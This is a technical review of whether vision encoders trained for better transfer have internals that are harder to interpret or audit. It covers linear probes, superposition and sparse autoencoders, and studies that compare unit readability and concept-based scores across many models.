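# Do training objectives that maximize transfer make a model's internals harder to audit?

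## How representations are trained, tested and audited

A pretrained model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of data before being put to a particular use. Many pretrained models serve as encoders, which turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers that other software can use. Researchers call any such list a representation and the encoder's final output an embedding. Developers usually choose between encoders by transfer, which is how well an encoder's representations serve tasks it wasn't trained for. Interpretability researchers want to know what the numbers stand for and which of them drive a model's behavior. It is an open question whether the training that does best on transfer also makes this work harder. Some researchers expect transfer and interpretability to conflict, others expect them to improve together, and others see little connection.

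An examiner cannot tell from a transfer score alone what an encoder has learned. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared their encoder of the same name with PEcore, which learned from images paired with text. They froze the weights of both encoders and put a simple classifier on top. Both encoders got 90.4% of images right on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the standard ImageNet test of object recognition. The researchers also tested the representations that each encoder computes for small patches of an image. A linear layer used these to outline the objects and surfaces in a scene, and scored 55.9 with DINOv3 and 38.9 with PEcore on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct outlines. An algorithm that groups similar patches without labels located an object in 66.1% of images in one test set with DINOv3 and in 14.2% with PEcore.

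The two encoders also differ in size and training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the training objective. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, using encoders that share one architecture and one pretraining dataset. Two of them, InfoMin and SeLa-v2, averaged 72.21% and 72.09% across eleven recognition datasets. When models built on these encoders estimated which way the surfaces in a room face, the average error was 32.45 degrees with InfoMin and 39.57 degrees with SeLa-v2.

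### How training shapes a representation

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures error. A representation tends to keep information that helps lower the loss and may drop the rest.

In supervised training, people label the data, and the loss falls as the network gives more probability to the right label. Labels pull examples of one class close together, as Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA*. Distinguishing examples within a class does not lower the loss. ImageNet, for example, has a single label for all traffic and street signs. At telling German traffic signs apart, a linear classifier on CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that learned from captions, beat one on the best ImageNet-trained encoder by 14.7 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, suggests ImageNet's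 coarse label as a possible reason.

Self-supervised learning does without human labels and takes its training signal from the data itself. Contrastive learning does this with matching pairs, such as two random crops of one photograph (CLIP, a close relative, pairs an image with its caption). The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. For one example, in the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, it reads:

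L = −log ( exp(s(u, v₀)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(u, vᵢ)/τ) ), with i running from 0 to K

Here u is the embedding of one crop and v₀ is the embedding of its true partner. The embeddings v₁ to v_K come from unrelated images and are called negatives. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner out of K + 1 candidates, and minus its logarithm is zero when that probability is 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. If there is one negative, and u has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the negative, the probability is 0.69 at τ = 1 and above 0.999 at τ = 0.1.

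Without negatives, a loss that pulled partners together would reach its minimum if the encoder gave every input the same vector, a trivial solution that *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) describes. The choice of pairs matters just as much, because it determines what the encoder can ignore. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) distorted colors at random because two crops of a photograph usually share a color distribution, which would let a network match them by color alone. These distortions can make the features lose color information. When Ericsson and colleagues tried to rebuild images from the features of thirteen self-supervised encoders, the color was poorer than in images rebuilt from a supervised encoder's features. Chen and colleagues also measured a loss of information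 directly. Their network applies the contrastive loss after a small extra module, which they discard after training. When the distortions included rotations, a classifier identified how far an image had turned with 67.6% accuracy from the layer before this module and 25.6% from the layer after it, where guessing gives 25%.

In *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning*, Karthik, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared contrastive and supervised encoders, keeping the architecture and image distortions the same. On photographs of toys, the contrastive encoder beat the supervised one by about 24 points at identifying the lighting and about 16 at identifying the camera's elevation. The researchers call this only modest evidence that labels focus an encoder on objects, because the contrastive encoder also identified the objects better.

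Self-distillation trains a network without negative examples. In DINO, the method behind DINOv3, two copies of one network receive different crops of an image. One copy, the student, learns to match the output of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. DINOv3 adds a second loss that works patch by patch, in which the student predicts the teacher's representation of patches hidden from the student. This may partly explain why DINOv3 does better than PEcore on patches, since a loss that matches whole images with whole captions does not directly constrain the representation of any one patch.

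DINO is an example of joint-embedding prediction, which trains an encoder so that the embedding of one view predicts the embedding of another. The two views might be the visible and hidden parts of an image. Again, the encoder could make prediction perfect by producing the same embedding for every input, and developers have tried many remedies for this collapse. Balestriero and LeCun push the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in every direction, which they prove is the best shape for linear probes.

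Language models mostly learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network reads text, computes a representation h, and scores every token in its vocabulary by the dot product of h with a learned vector for that token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores give to the actual next token. The calculation closely resembles InfoNCE, with the vocabulary in place of the K + 1 candidates. The representation h has to contain whatever information helps predict the next token, which can be spelling, grammar, the topic or a fact about the world.

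### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that someone trains on a frozen representation, and its accuracy is the usual measure of transfer. The appendix of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* sets out a typical protocol:

1. Freeze the encoder and remove any classification layer at its end.
2. Run every image of a labelled dataset through the encoder once and store the resulting vectors.
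3. Fit a logistic regression to the training vectors. It gives each class a list of weights, and the class with the highest weighted sum wins.
4. Repeat the fit with different penalties on large weights, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶, and keep the penalty that does best on a validation set.
5. Put the validation images back into the training data, and report accuracy on test images that played no part so far.

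For numerical targets, probes use least squares instead of logistic regression. The probe β minimizes ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖², where the rows of Z are the embeddings, y is the vector of targets, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The obvious alternative to a linear probe is fine-tuning, which continues training the whole encoder for each new task. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but the CLIP team saw this as part of the problem, because an encoder that adapts to each dataset can make up for what pretraining failed to teach it and so hide the failure. A linear probe has very few settings to tune, which made it more practical for the team to compare 66 models on 27 datasets, a total of 1,782 evaluations. The test also resembles how people use encoders in practice, with one frozen network used for many small tasks.

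Another reason to keep the probe simple is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence about the representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes one check, the control task, which separates what the representation contributes from what the probe could have learned anyway. However, a simple probe can miss information that the features contain. When van den Oord and colleagues identified speech sounds from frozen features, a linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5%.

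### What probe accuracy leaves open

A small encoder might have two units, where a unit is one coordinate of the representation (in a large network, a single neuron or channel). The first unit encodes how red an object is, r, and the second encodes how large it is, s, so h = (r, s). Another encoder computes h′ = (r + s, s). Its first unit responds to both redness and size, so a person who looked at the images that activate it most would have trouble naming it. A linear probe can still recover redness exactly from either encoder, with weights (1, 0) on the first and (1, −1) on the second. The two probes give the same output on every input because (r + s) − s = r.

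The general case takes one line. Let A be any invertible matrix and let h′ = Ah. Replace the probe's weights w by w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then

w′ᵀh′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAh = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh.

Every linear probe on h therefore has a counterpart on h′ with identical outputs, so the best probe on each reaches the same accuracy. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) proves the matching result for predictors that maximize likelihood, which include logistic regression without a penalty. The top model on a benchmark could represent one property per unit or mix the properties thoroughly across units, and its score would be the same.

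In practice, probes are trained with a penalty on their weights, which weakens the result but does not remove it. The usual penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector w. A rotation preserves lengths, so the penalized probe also performs identically after any rotation, and a rotation can mix every unit with every other (the Network Dissection project tried this on a real vision network). This does not hold for a penalty that favors probes with few nonzero weights. In a simulation, Lachapelle and colleagues found that such probes did better on unmixed representations when each task depended on only 5% of the factors and examples were scarce. The advantage disappeared with more examples.

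The training loss does not necessarily determine the arrangement either. In a language model, multiplying h by A and every token vector by A⁻ᵀ leaves all the scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Lachapelle and colleagues cite earlier proofs that training determines the representations of classifiers, contrastive encoders and language models only up to a linear change of this kind. These proofs consider only the loss, but most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which may favor some arrangements over others in practice.

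Probe accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the representation the probed property accounts for. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained small networks on artificial data with exactly two underlying factors. Probes recovered the factors perfectly from two networks that differed only in how strongly training had penalized large weights. When the researchers instead predicted the representation from the factors, the factors explained 99% of its variation in the network with the penalty and 78% in the other. Even an untrained network with random weights passed the probe test once it had about a hundred units, so an auditor relying on the probe could not have told the three networks apart. In such untrained networks, the share of variation explained by the factors levelled off near 20%.

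### Units, features and superposition

Interpretability researchers often look for features rather than units. A feature is a direction in representation space that stands for one property of the input, and it may not line up with any single unit. In the second toy encoder, for example, making an object larger moves the representation along (1, 1), which involves both units. A common working assumption is that each input activates a few features and that its representation is roughly their sum. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states this assumption for learned representations in general.

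If few features are active at a time, a network can store more features than it has units. This is called superposition. Suppose two units have to hold three features, with fur at (1, 0), wheels at (−0.5, 0.87) and text at (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three directions are equally spaced. An image of a furry animal gives (1, 0). Its dot product with the fur direction is 1 and with each of the other two is −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values correctly detects only fur. A furry animal in a cart gives (0.5, 0.87), and the same rule detects both fur and wheels, but at about 0.5 each instead of 1. If the image also contains text, the three directions cancel to (0, 0), the same result as for an image with none of these features. Superposition therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together, but no unit has a single meaning.

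A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to undo this. It trains on representations from the model under study and learns to rewrite each representation h as a list a of non-negative numbers, one for each entry in a large dictionary D of learned directions. Training typically minimizes ‖h − Da‖² + λΣaⱼ. The first term penalizes error in rebuilding h, and the second keeps most of the numbers at zero. Some versions instead keep only the k largest. In the toy case, a good dictionary has three entries, and (0.5, 0.87) comes out as one part fur plus one part wheels. A person still has to work out what each entry means. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that, on two small language models and with several kinds of SAE, a probe using about ten dictionary entries recovered most of the accuracy of a probe using the whole representation.

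### Reading, changing and auditing a model

Interpretability, controllability and auditability are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, in the training images of Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. On test images with mismatched backgrounds, Karthik and colleagues' supervised encoder was more accurate than their contrastive one, which suggests that the contrastive encoder had retained more information about the background.

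Interpretability is how well people can tell what a unit or feature responds to. An examiner collects the images that activate a feature most, guesses what they have in common, such as water, and tests the guess on new images. One measure of interpretability is the share of units that match a list of labelled concepts. Another is how well people predict when a unit will respond. The two may disagree, so any interpretability score depends on the measure used.

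Controllability is how precisely a change to the internals alters the intended behavior and nothing else. To test it, the examiner removes the "water" direction, then records whether the classifier now gets the mismatched birds right and whether anything unrelated has changed. The best direction for reading a property is not always the best one for changing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains this algebraically. When h becomes Ah, a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, while a steering vector v, which an examiner adds to h to change behavior, becomes Av. In the toy encoder h′ = (r + s, s), the probe for redness is (1, −1), but the examiner must add (1, 0) to make an object one step redder without changing its size. Adding the probe would make the object two steps redder and one step smaller.

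Auditability is how reliably, and with how little effort, an examiner with access to the internals can find out what a model represents and what drives its behavior. Here nobody tells the examiner about the backgrounds. Natural measures are how often examiners find the flaw, how many hours they need, and how often they report flaws that do not exist. Readable features should help, but a clear "water" feature is of little use if no one thinks to look at it among a hundred thousand others, and its presence does not show that the classifier relies on it. An examiner who already suspects the background can label some images and train a probe, and with enough labels the probe will work about as well on a scrambled representation as on a readable one. The arrangement of the internals therefore matters most for problems that the examiner has not thought of and so has no labels for.

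## The view that more accurate models are harder to read

A network may classify images better by using visual distinctions that people do not normally make, which may make its units harder to name. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) give the strongest evidence for this view in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They built an automatic test of how well people can tell what a unit responds to and ran it on more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less readable units. An earlier study of nine models with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), had found only that better classifiers were not necessarily more readable.

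### The Machine Interpretability Score

The automatic test copies one that Judy Borowski and colleagues designed for people. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then has to pick which of two new images, called queries, activates the unit more. Someone who has worked out that the unit responds to dog ears will pick the query with dog ears, while someone who sees no pattern will be right about half the time.

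Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and whose developers had tuned it to match human ratings. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the ImageNet training images by how much they activate the unit, and keep the 200 at the top and the 200 at the bottom.
2. In each group of 200, use the 180 most extreme images as examples and the other 20 as queries. Divide them into 20 tasks, each with nine strong examples, nine weak examples, one strong query and one weak query.
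3. Take the average similarity of the strong query to the strong examples, and subtract its average similarity to the weak examples. Call the result Δ₊. Do the same for the weak query and call the result Δ₋.
4. Convert the two numbers into the probability of a right match, p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
5. Average p over the 20 tasks. This is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

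The constant α sets how strongly p responds to the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋. The researchers fitted only this number to human answers, using 5% of the units for which they had them. They give its value as 0.16. DreamSim's ratings are cosine similarities, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ cannot exceed 4, and multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66. The published scores are much higher, which makes sense if the procedure divides by 0.16 instead. In that case, if each query is closer to its own group by 0.2, the difference is 0.4 and p is 0.92. If neither query resembles one group more than the other, p is 0.5.

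The nine-model study had collected human scores for 767 units, with about 30 participants per unit. When Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores by model, the correlation between human and machine scores was 0.98. For individual units it was 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.82 that they estimated from the noise in the human answers. The result for individual units is the more demanding check, because an older similarity measure, LPIPS, also reached 0.98 across models but only about 0.5 across units.

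The researchers then used the score to make predictions about untested units. In each of two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores (the easy units) and the 42 with the lowest (the hard units). The easy units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the hard ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. When 236 people took the test, they did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the predictions and the human results was 0.85.

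High-scoring units also seem to be less specific to one network. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) matched each unit in four vision models to the unit in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most. In all 12 pairings, units with higher scores tended to have closer matches. Knowing one model may therefore help an examiner least with the units in another model that are hardest to read.

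The score's main weakness is that it uses only extreme images. A unit that responds very strongly to dogs and moderately to cars could score high, because no car would appear among the examples or queries. The score therefore measures how easily people can recognize what activates a unit most, which may be only part of what the unit does.

### Comparing 835 models

Almost all of the 835 models came from timm, a public library of vision models. Their architectures and training data varied, but all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage, so their ImageNet accuracy does not directly measure transfer. The researchers estimated that a comparison of this size with human participants would have cost more than a billion dollars.

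The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The paper's figure gives the correlation between accuracy and average score as −0.54, or −0.59 using the models' ranks, while the text gives −0.5 and −0.55. The relationship is moderate either way, and accuracy accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in scores.

Readability also did not fall evenly as accuracy rose. The paper lists the models that no other model beat on both measures. Among these, GoogLeNet had an accuracy of 69.15% and a readability score of 0.908. A version of ResNet-50 was 12 points more accurate and scored 0.901. Readability fell more over the next seven points of accuracy, with CAFormer reaching 88.06% and scoring 0.864. A developer could thus have had much better accuracy than GoogLeNet's with almost no loss of readability, but getting the best accuracy available meant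 a larger loss.

Average scores don't show that the models differed mostly in their least readable units. The most readable units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. In the models with the widest spread, a separate cluster of units, for which the example images were almost no help, scored just above 0.5. If every unit became slightly less clear, an examiner could compensate by looking at more images. But if some units are close to unreadable, an examiner who goes through the network unit by unit will learn almost nothing about what those units do.

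Accuracy may not cause these differences. The four models with the widest spread were all ResMLP or GMixer networks, which use fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention to combine information from different parts of an image. Units in convolutional and linear layers scored slightly higher than units in normalization layers. Layer normalization, which is standard in transformers, scored lower than batch normalization, which is common in older convolutional networks. Many of the most accurate models are transformers, so part of the correlation could come from their architecture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a human study of six models, found no significant correlation between accuracy and interpretability.

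### Readability during training

Tracking one network through training keeps the architecture constant. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images, and measured its accuracy and average score after each. Before training, when the weights were random, the score was already well above 0.5. The units seemed to respond mostly to color, which people can easily see. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one epoch, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising.

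The jump in the first epoch came mainly from the later layers, and the early layers did not improve at first. Training therefore initially made the network both more accurate and more readable, and the conflict appeared only later. This is better evidence than the comparison between models, but it comes from a single run with one architecture and one training recipe. The learning rate and the size of the weights, among other things, also change during training and could affect readability.

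Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found a similar rise and fall in a different measure. They used a dataset in which people had looked at a small image and two distorted copies of it, and had chosen the copy that looked closer to the original. The researchers checked how often the distances between a network's representations agreed with these choices. An untrained network scored 64.3. People themselves scored only 73.9, because they do not always agree with one another. More accurate networks scored higher up to a point and lower beyond it. A ResNet-18 with 52.0% accuracy scored 68.5, for example, while an EfficientNet with 66.3% accuracy scored 67.2. (These accuracies are low because the images were only 64 pixels wide.)

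The best scores came from networks with accuracies between 20% and 40%, including shallow networks and networks trained for only a few epochs. Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including how sensitive the networks were to distortions, but could not identify the cause. Their results suggest that the final part of training can move a network away from human perception in more than one way. However, they measured whole representations, so the results do not show that individual units became harder to read.

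### Simple and complex detectors

Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesize that readability falls because simple detectors are replaced during training by complex ones that are harder to describe. At the start, they suggest, a network can improve fastest by learning to detect simple features such as colors and basic shapes. People can recognize these features easily, but they are only weakly informative about the class of an image. For example, a lot of blue makes a fish more likely. The researchers looked at the images that most activated a few of the units whose scores fell most. After the first epoch, the images shared an obvious visual pattern, but by the end of training the pattern was less clear.

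Training on ImageNet rewards a network for learning distinctions that most people do not know, such as those between its many classes of dog breeds. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* by evhub (2019) that studying ImageNet models had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dogs apart. Units that make such distinctions might be readable to a dog breeder but not to the average study participant.

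If the hypothesis is right, complex features should appear later in training than simple ones. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, tested this on a ResNet-50 that they had trained themselves. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer just before the classifier and gave each one a complexity score:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ, with l running over the network's n layers

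Here Iₗ is how much a linear probe on layer l can recover about the feature. A feature's complexity is low if probes can recover it from the early layers onwards, and high if they can recover it only in layers near the end. Detectors for grass, sky and lines had low complexity, while detectors for whiskers and insect legs had high complexity. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late in training it became recoverable was close to 0.5, which supports the order that the hypothesis assumes.

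Feature complexity may be part of the explanation, but other findings show that it cannot be all of it. In the same study, the average complexity of features rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas readability in the other ResNet-50 kept falling until the end of training. The features that mattered most for the network's decisions became simpler over time. A feature that takes a network many layers to compute can also be obvious to a person, as whiskers and insect legs are. Zimmermann and colleagues found that deeper layers within a network tended to have higher readability scores, although complex features should be most common there.

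The hypothesis also suggests that readability will keep falling as models improve. In 2019, Olah sketched a different path, which *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* describes as a vague intuition. In this view, as models get stronger, their concepts are first confused, then crisp and much like human ones, then increasingly alien. Olah expected that people could still understand many of the alien concepts, but with more and more effort. The 835 models show no sign of a recovery at the top of the range, since none of those at least as accurate as CAFormer scored higher than its 0.864. But all 835 are image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about much stronger systems.

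### Crowded units

Superposition could also explain the decline. If a network keeps learning new features while its number of units stays the same, more features have to share each unit. The units would then become harder to read even if every feature were simple.

If this explanation is right, wider layers should be more readable because they have more room. Zimmermann and colleagues found some evidence for this. They sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by their width relative to other layers in the same network. The correlation between the groups' average width and average score was 0.94. Across individual layers it was only 0.26, so width is a poor predictor of a single layer's readability. For batch normalization layers it was 0.06. The effect may also come from something correlated with width, such as depth. The researchers treat the result as a hint that widening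 a network, rather than adding layers, could make it more readable.

SAEs provide a more direct test, because they are meant to undo superposition. The researchers trained standard SAEs and a modified design, called gated SAEs, on one layer of GoogLeNet. Neither type systematically raised the score. However, the layer's own units already averaged 0.912, which left little room for improvement. On a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, standard SAEs with ten times as many features as units raised the average to as much as 0.922.

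A small pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also favored SAEs. An automatic rater scored sets of generated images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept. A hundred randomly chosen neurons averaged 2.24, and a hundred SAE features scored substantially higher.

These results suggest that some units are hard to read because of how the network arranges its features, and that an examiner with an SAE can partly correct for this. Zimmermann and colleagues did not use SAE features to repeat their comparison of 835 models, so it is unclear whether the more accurate models would still be less readable.

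## The view that transfer and interpretability rise together

Most transfer tests use labels that people chose, such as bird species or kinds of scenery. A linear probe can do well on them only if the representation separates the labelled categories. An encoder that does well on many tests must therefore separate many human categories, which should make it easier for people to read. The main evidence for this view comes from *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which found that more accurate image encoders lost a smaller share of their accuracy when a classifier could use only a limited set of concepts.

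The argument covers only the categories in the tests. An encoder could separate every bird species in a dataset and also contain much that people have no words for. Shen and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much of the information useful for a task fits into concepts people understand.

### The Inherent Interpretability Score

Their measure, the Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS), translates a representation into a list of concepts and checks how much accuracy the translation costs. For one encoder and one dataset, the steps are:

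1. Collect a library of M concepts and find a vector in representation space for each.
2. Take the dot product of an image's representation h with each vector. The results are the image's M concept scores.
3. Choose a sparsity s between 0 and 1, and set that share of the scores to zero, starting with those closest to zero. Multiply each remaining score by the amount by which its size exceeds the cutoff.
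4. Train a linear classifier on the remaining scores. Divide its accuracy by the accuracy of a linear classifier on h, and call the ratio R(s).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several values of s, and take the area under the curve:

IIS = ∫ R(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 1

Suppose a classifier on h gets 80% of images right. A classifier on all the concept scores gets 76%, one on the strongest half gets 72%, and one on the strongest tenth gets 60%. The ratios of these three accuracies to the first are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75. With no concepts left, the classifier can only guess, so with many classes the ratio is close to zero. The area under straight lines joining these points is about 0.83. An encoder whose four accuracies were 60%, 57%, 54% and 45% would have the same ratios and the same score, so the IIS does not rise automatically with accuracy.

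Shen and colleagues used four concept libraries. Three consist of pieces of images. The first uses randomly chosen pieces, the second groups similar pieces, and the third learns the grouping that makes classification most accurate. The fourth consists of phrases. GPT-3, a language model, listed the important features of each class and things people often see around it. CLIP then rated how well each phrase fitted each image, and the researchers learned a vector for each phrase that reproduced these ratings. For ImageNet, each visual library had 200 concepts and the text library had 4,751.

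Rotating the whole representation space changes neither the IIS nor the accuracy of a linear probe, so a high IIS does not mean that single units are readable. This is one reason the IIS could rise with accuracy while the Machine Interpretability Score, which tests units one at a time, falls.

### More accurate encoders score higher

Shen and colleagues tested 14 image models from two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformer families, ViT and Swin. All had been trained on ImageNet labels, at least in the final stage. The tests used ImageNet, the bird photographs in CUB-200, and the small everyday images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The encoders stayed frozen, so accuracy on the last three datasets measures transfer.

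More accurate models tended to have a higher IIS with all four libraries on ImageNet and with the text library on the other datasets. The pattern was clearest within a model family. On the bird photographs, for example, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 63.4% and an IIS of 0.695, while the much deeper ResNet-152 had 68.0% and 0.780. The same relationship held in video models. Some differences were small. On photographs of skin lesions, the IIS was 0.912 for ResNet-18 and 0.915 for ResNet-152.

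A high IIS is useful because an examiner can replace the final classifier with one that uses only concepts. On ImageNet, such a classifier got 78.5% of images right with ViT-B, compared with 80.6% for the full representation. With the larger ViT-L, the figures were 86.9% and 88.0%. People can also correct this kind of classifier by hand. In one example, setting the contribution of wrong concepts, such as an oven, to zero changed the prediction from "dishwasher" to "washing machine". But the examiner then understands the new classifier, which may not reach its decisions in the same way as the old one.

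It is less clear that the IIS measures human understanding. One of the libraries consists of random pieces of images, which people may not recognize as concepts, yet the relationship between IIS and accuracy still held. It also held when the researchers removed the strongest concepts first instead of the weakest. The scores on the bird photographs then fell to 0.284 for ResNet-18 and 0.354 for ResNet-152, but the order of the five ResNets did not change. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship does not depend on how they remove concepts. The result could also arise because more accurate networks store class information in a way that survives almost any compression, whether or not people can understand what remains. The IIS also does not count concepts missing from the library.

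Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) had earlier found a similar relationship among self-supervised encoders, using a different method. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, they turned the linear probe around. Their reverse probe predicts from an image's labels where its representation lies. The researchers first sorted ImageNet images into 1,000 clusters with similar representations. They then described each image by its ImageNet class and by the objects, scenes, materials and textures that other trained models detected in it. A linear model learned to predict the cluster from this description. The measure of interpretability is how much the description reduces uncertainty about the cluster:

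I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

H is entropy, the average amount of information needed to identify the cluster. If four equal-sized clusters contain red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles respectively, identifying an image's cluster takes two bits. Color and shape together provide both bits, so I is 2, while color alone provides one. An ordinary probe might miss this structure. For example, if the two red clusters were at opposite corners of a square and the two blue clusters were at the other corners, no straight line could separate red from blue.

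Across encoders with the ResNet-50 architecture, the reverse probe's accuracy correlated strongly with ordinary linear-probe accuracy, but the rankings differed. DINO had a linear-probe accuracy of 75.3%, and PCL-v2, a contrastive method that also uses clustering, had 67.6%. On I, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, they scored 68.7 and 68.9. Methods that use clustering during training generally scored higher on I than others with similar linear-probe accuracy, which may be partly because I depends on clusters.

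The better encoders mainly came closer to ImageNet's own categories. With only ImageNet labels as the description, MoCo-v1, an early contrastive encoder, scored 47.7, and its successor MoCo-v3 scored 67.7. Adding scene labels raised MoCo-v1's score by 2.9 points and MoCo-v3's by only 0.3. The encoder trained on ImageNet labels scored 83.2 with all the labels, well above the best self-supervised ResNet-50 at 71.5. These results fit the argument that an encoder that separates human categories contains them, but they suggest that the argument applies most strongly to the benchmark's categories, which may not be the ones an auditor needs.

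Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, compared vision encoders by the explanations they support. For each class, a language model wrote a tree of visual attributes, such as the parts of a dog and what each looks like. The researchers collected images of every attribute and ran them through the encoder. To explain the classification of a new photograph, their method picks the attributes whose images have representations most similar to the photograph's. Each explanation's score, from 0 to 100, is the overlap between the resulting tree and one that human annotators had checked.

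Among six ResNet-50 encoders trained with different methods, the overlap rose with accuracy. It was 23.7 for SimCLR, the contrastive method of Chen and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 69.2%, and 26.0 for the supervised encoder, which had 76.1%. But a more accurate model may score better simply because it names the class correctly more often, since the explanation uses the tree for the predicted class. Yang and Wang's own baseline supports this. Among supervised ResNets, the overlap rose from 23.9 with 18 layers to 26.5 with 101 layers. With attributes picked at random from the tree, it rose almost as much, from 22.5 to 24.9. The explanations were better than random ones, but their advantage hardly grew with accuracy.

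### Longer training has mixed effects

Shen and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B through training on ImageNet. The IIS was high at the start only because the representation and the concepts gave similarly low accuracy, which made their ratio high. Later, the IIS gradually rose along with accuracy. In Zimmermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, by contrast, the average readability of units fell over most of training.

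In Laina and colleagues' results, whether interpretability rises with transfer depends on the training method. For SwAV, which uses clustering, going from 200 to 800 epochs raised linear-probe accuracy from 73.9% to 75.3%, while interpretability fell from 69.2 to 68.8. For DeepCluster-v2, going from 400 to 800 epochs raised accuracy from 74.3% to 75.2%, while interpretability fell from 70.9 to 69.4. For the contrastive method MoCo-v2, going from 200 to 800 epochs raised accuracy from 67.7% to 71.1% and interpretability from 64.8 to 69.0. A developer who used the linear probe to decide when to stop training would therefore have gained interpretability with MoCo-v2 and lost a little with the other two.

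Studies of single neurons are also mixed. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured what they call clarity. They collected the images that activate a neuron most and cropped them to the relevant region. A separate vision model then turned each crop into a vector v. With n crops, the neuron's clarity is the average similarity between them:

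clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

A neuron that responds only to flamingo feathers scores high, and one that responds to both feathers and sunsets scores lower. In user studies, the researchers' interpretability measures, including clarity, correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74.

Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of which had more extensive training and higher accuracy. In the layer before the classifier, the more accurate version's neurons were clearer and tended to be more specific. The less accurate version used one mop-like feature to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the more accurate version had a separate feature for the dog. This example fits the argument about human categories, since better separation of two classes also produced a feature that is easier to name.

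However, when the researchers trained smaller sets of networks on part of ImageNet for up to 400 epochs, clarity fell as training continued, mostly in the first 100 epochs. The researchers suggest that the neurons came to represent more complex concepts, and that the networks may have memorized the smaller dataset instead of learning features that generalize. Training networks to recognize many classes, rather than only to tell animals from objects, generally made neurons clearer but also more likely to respond to several distinct things.

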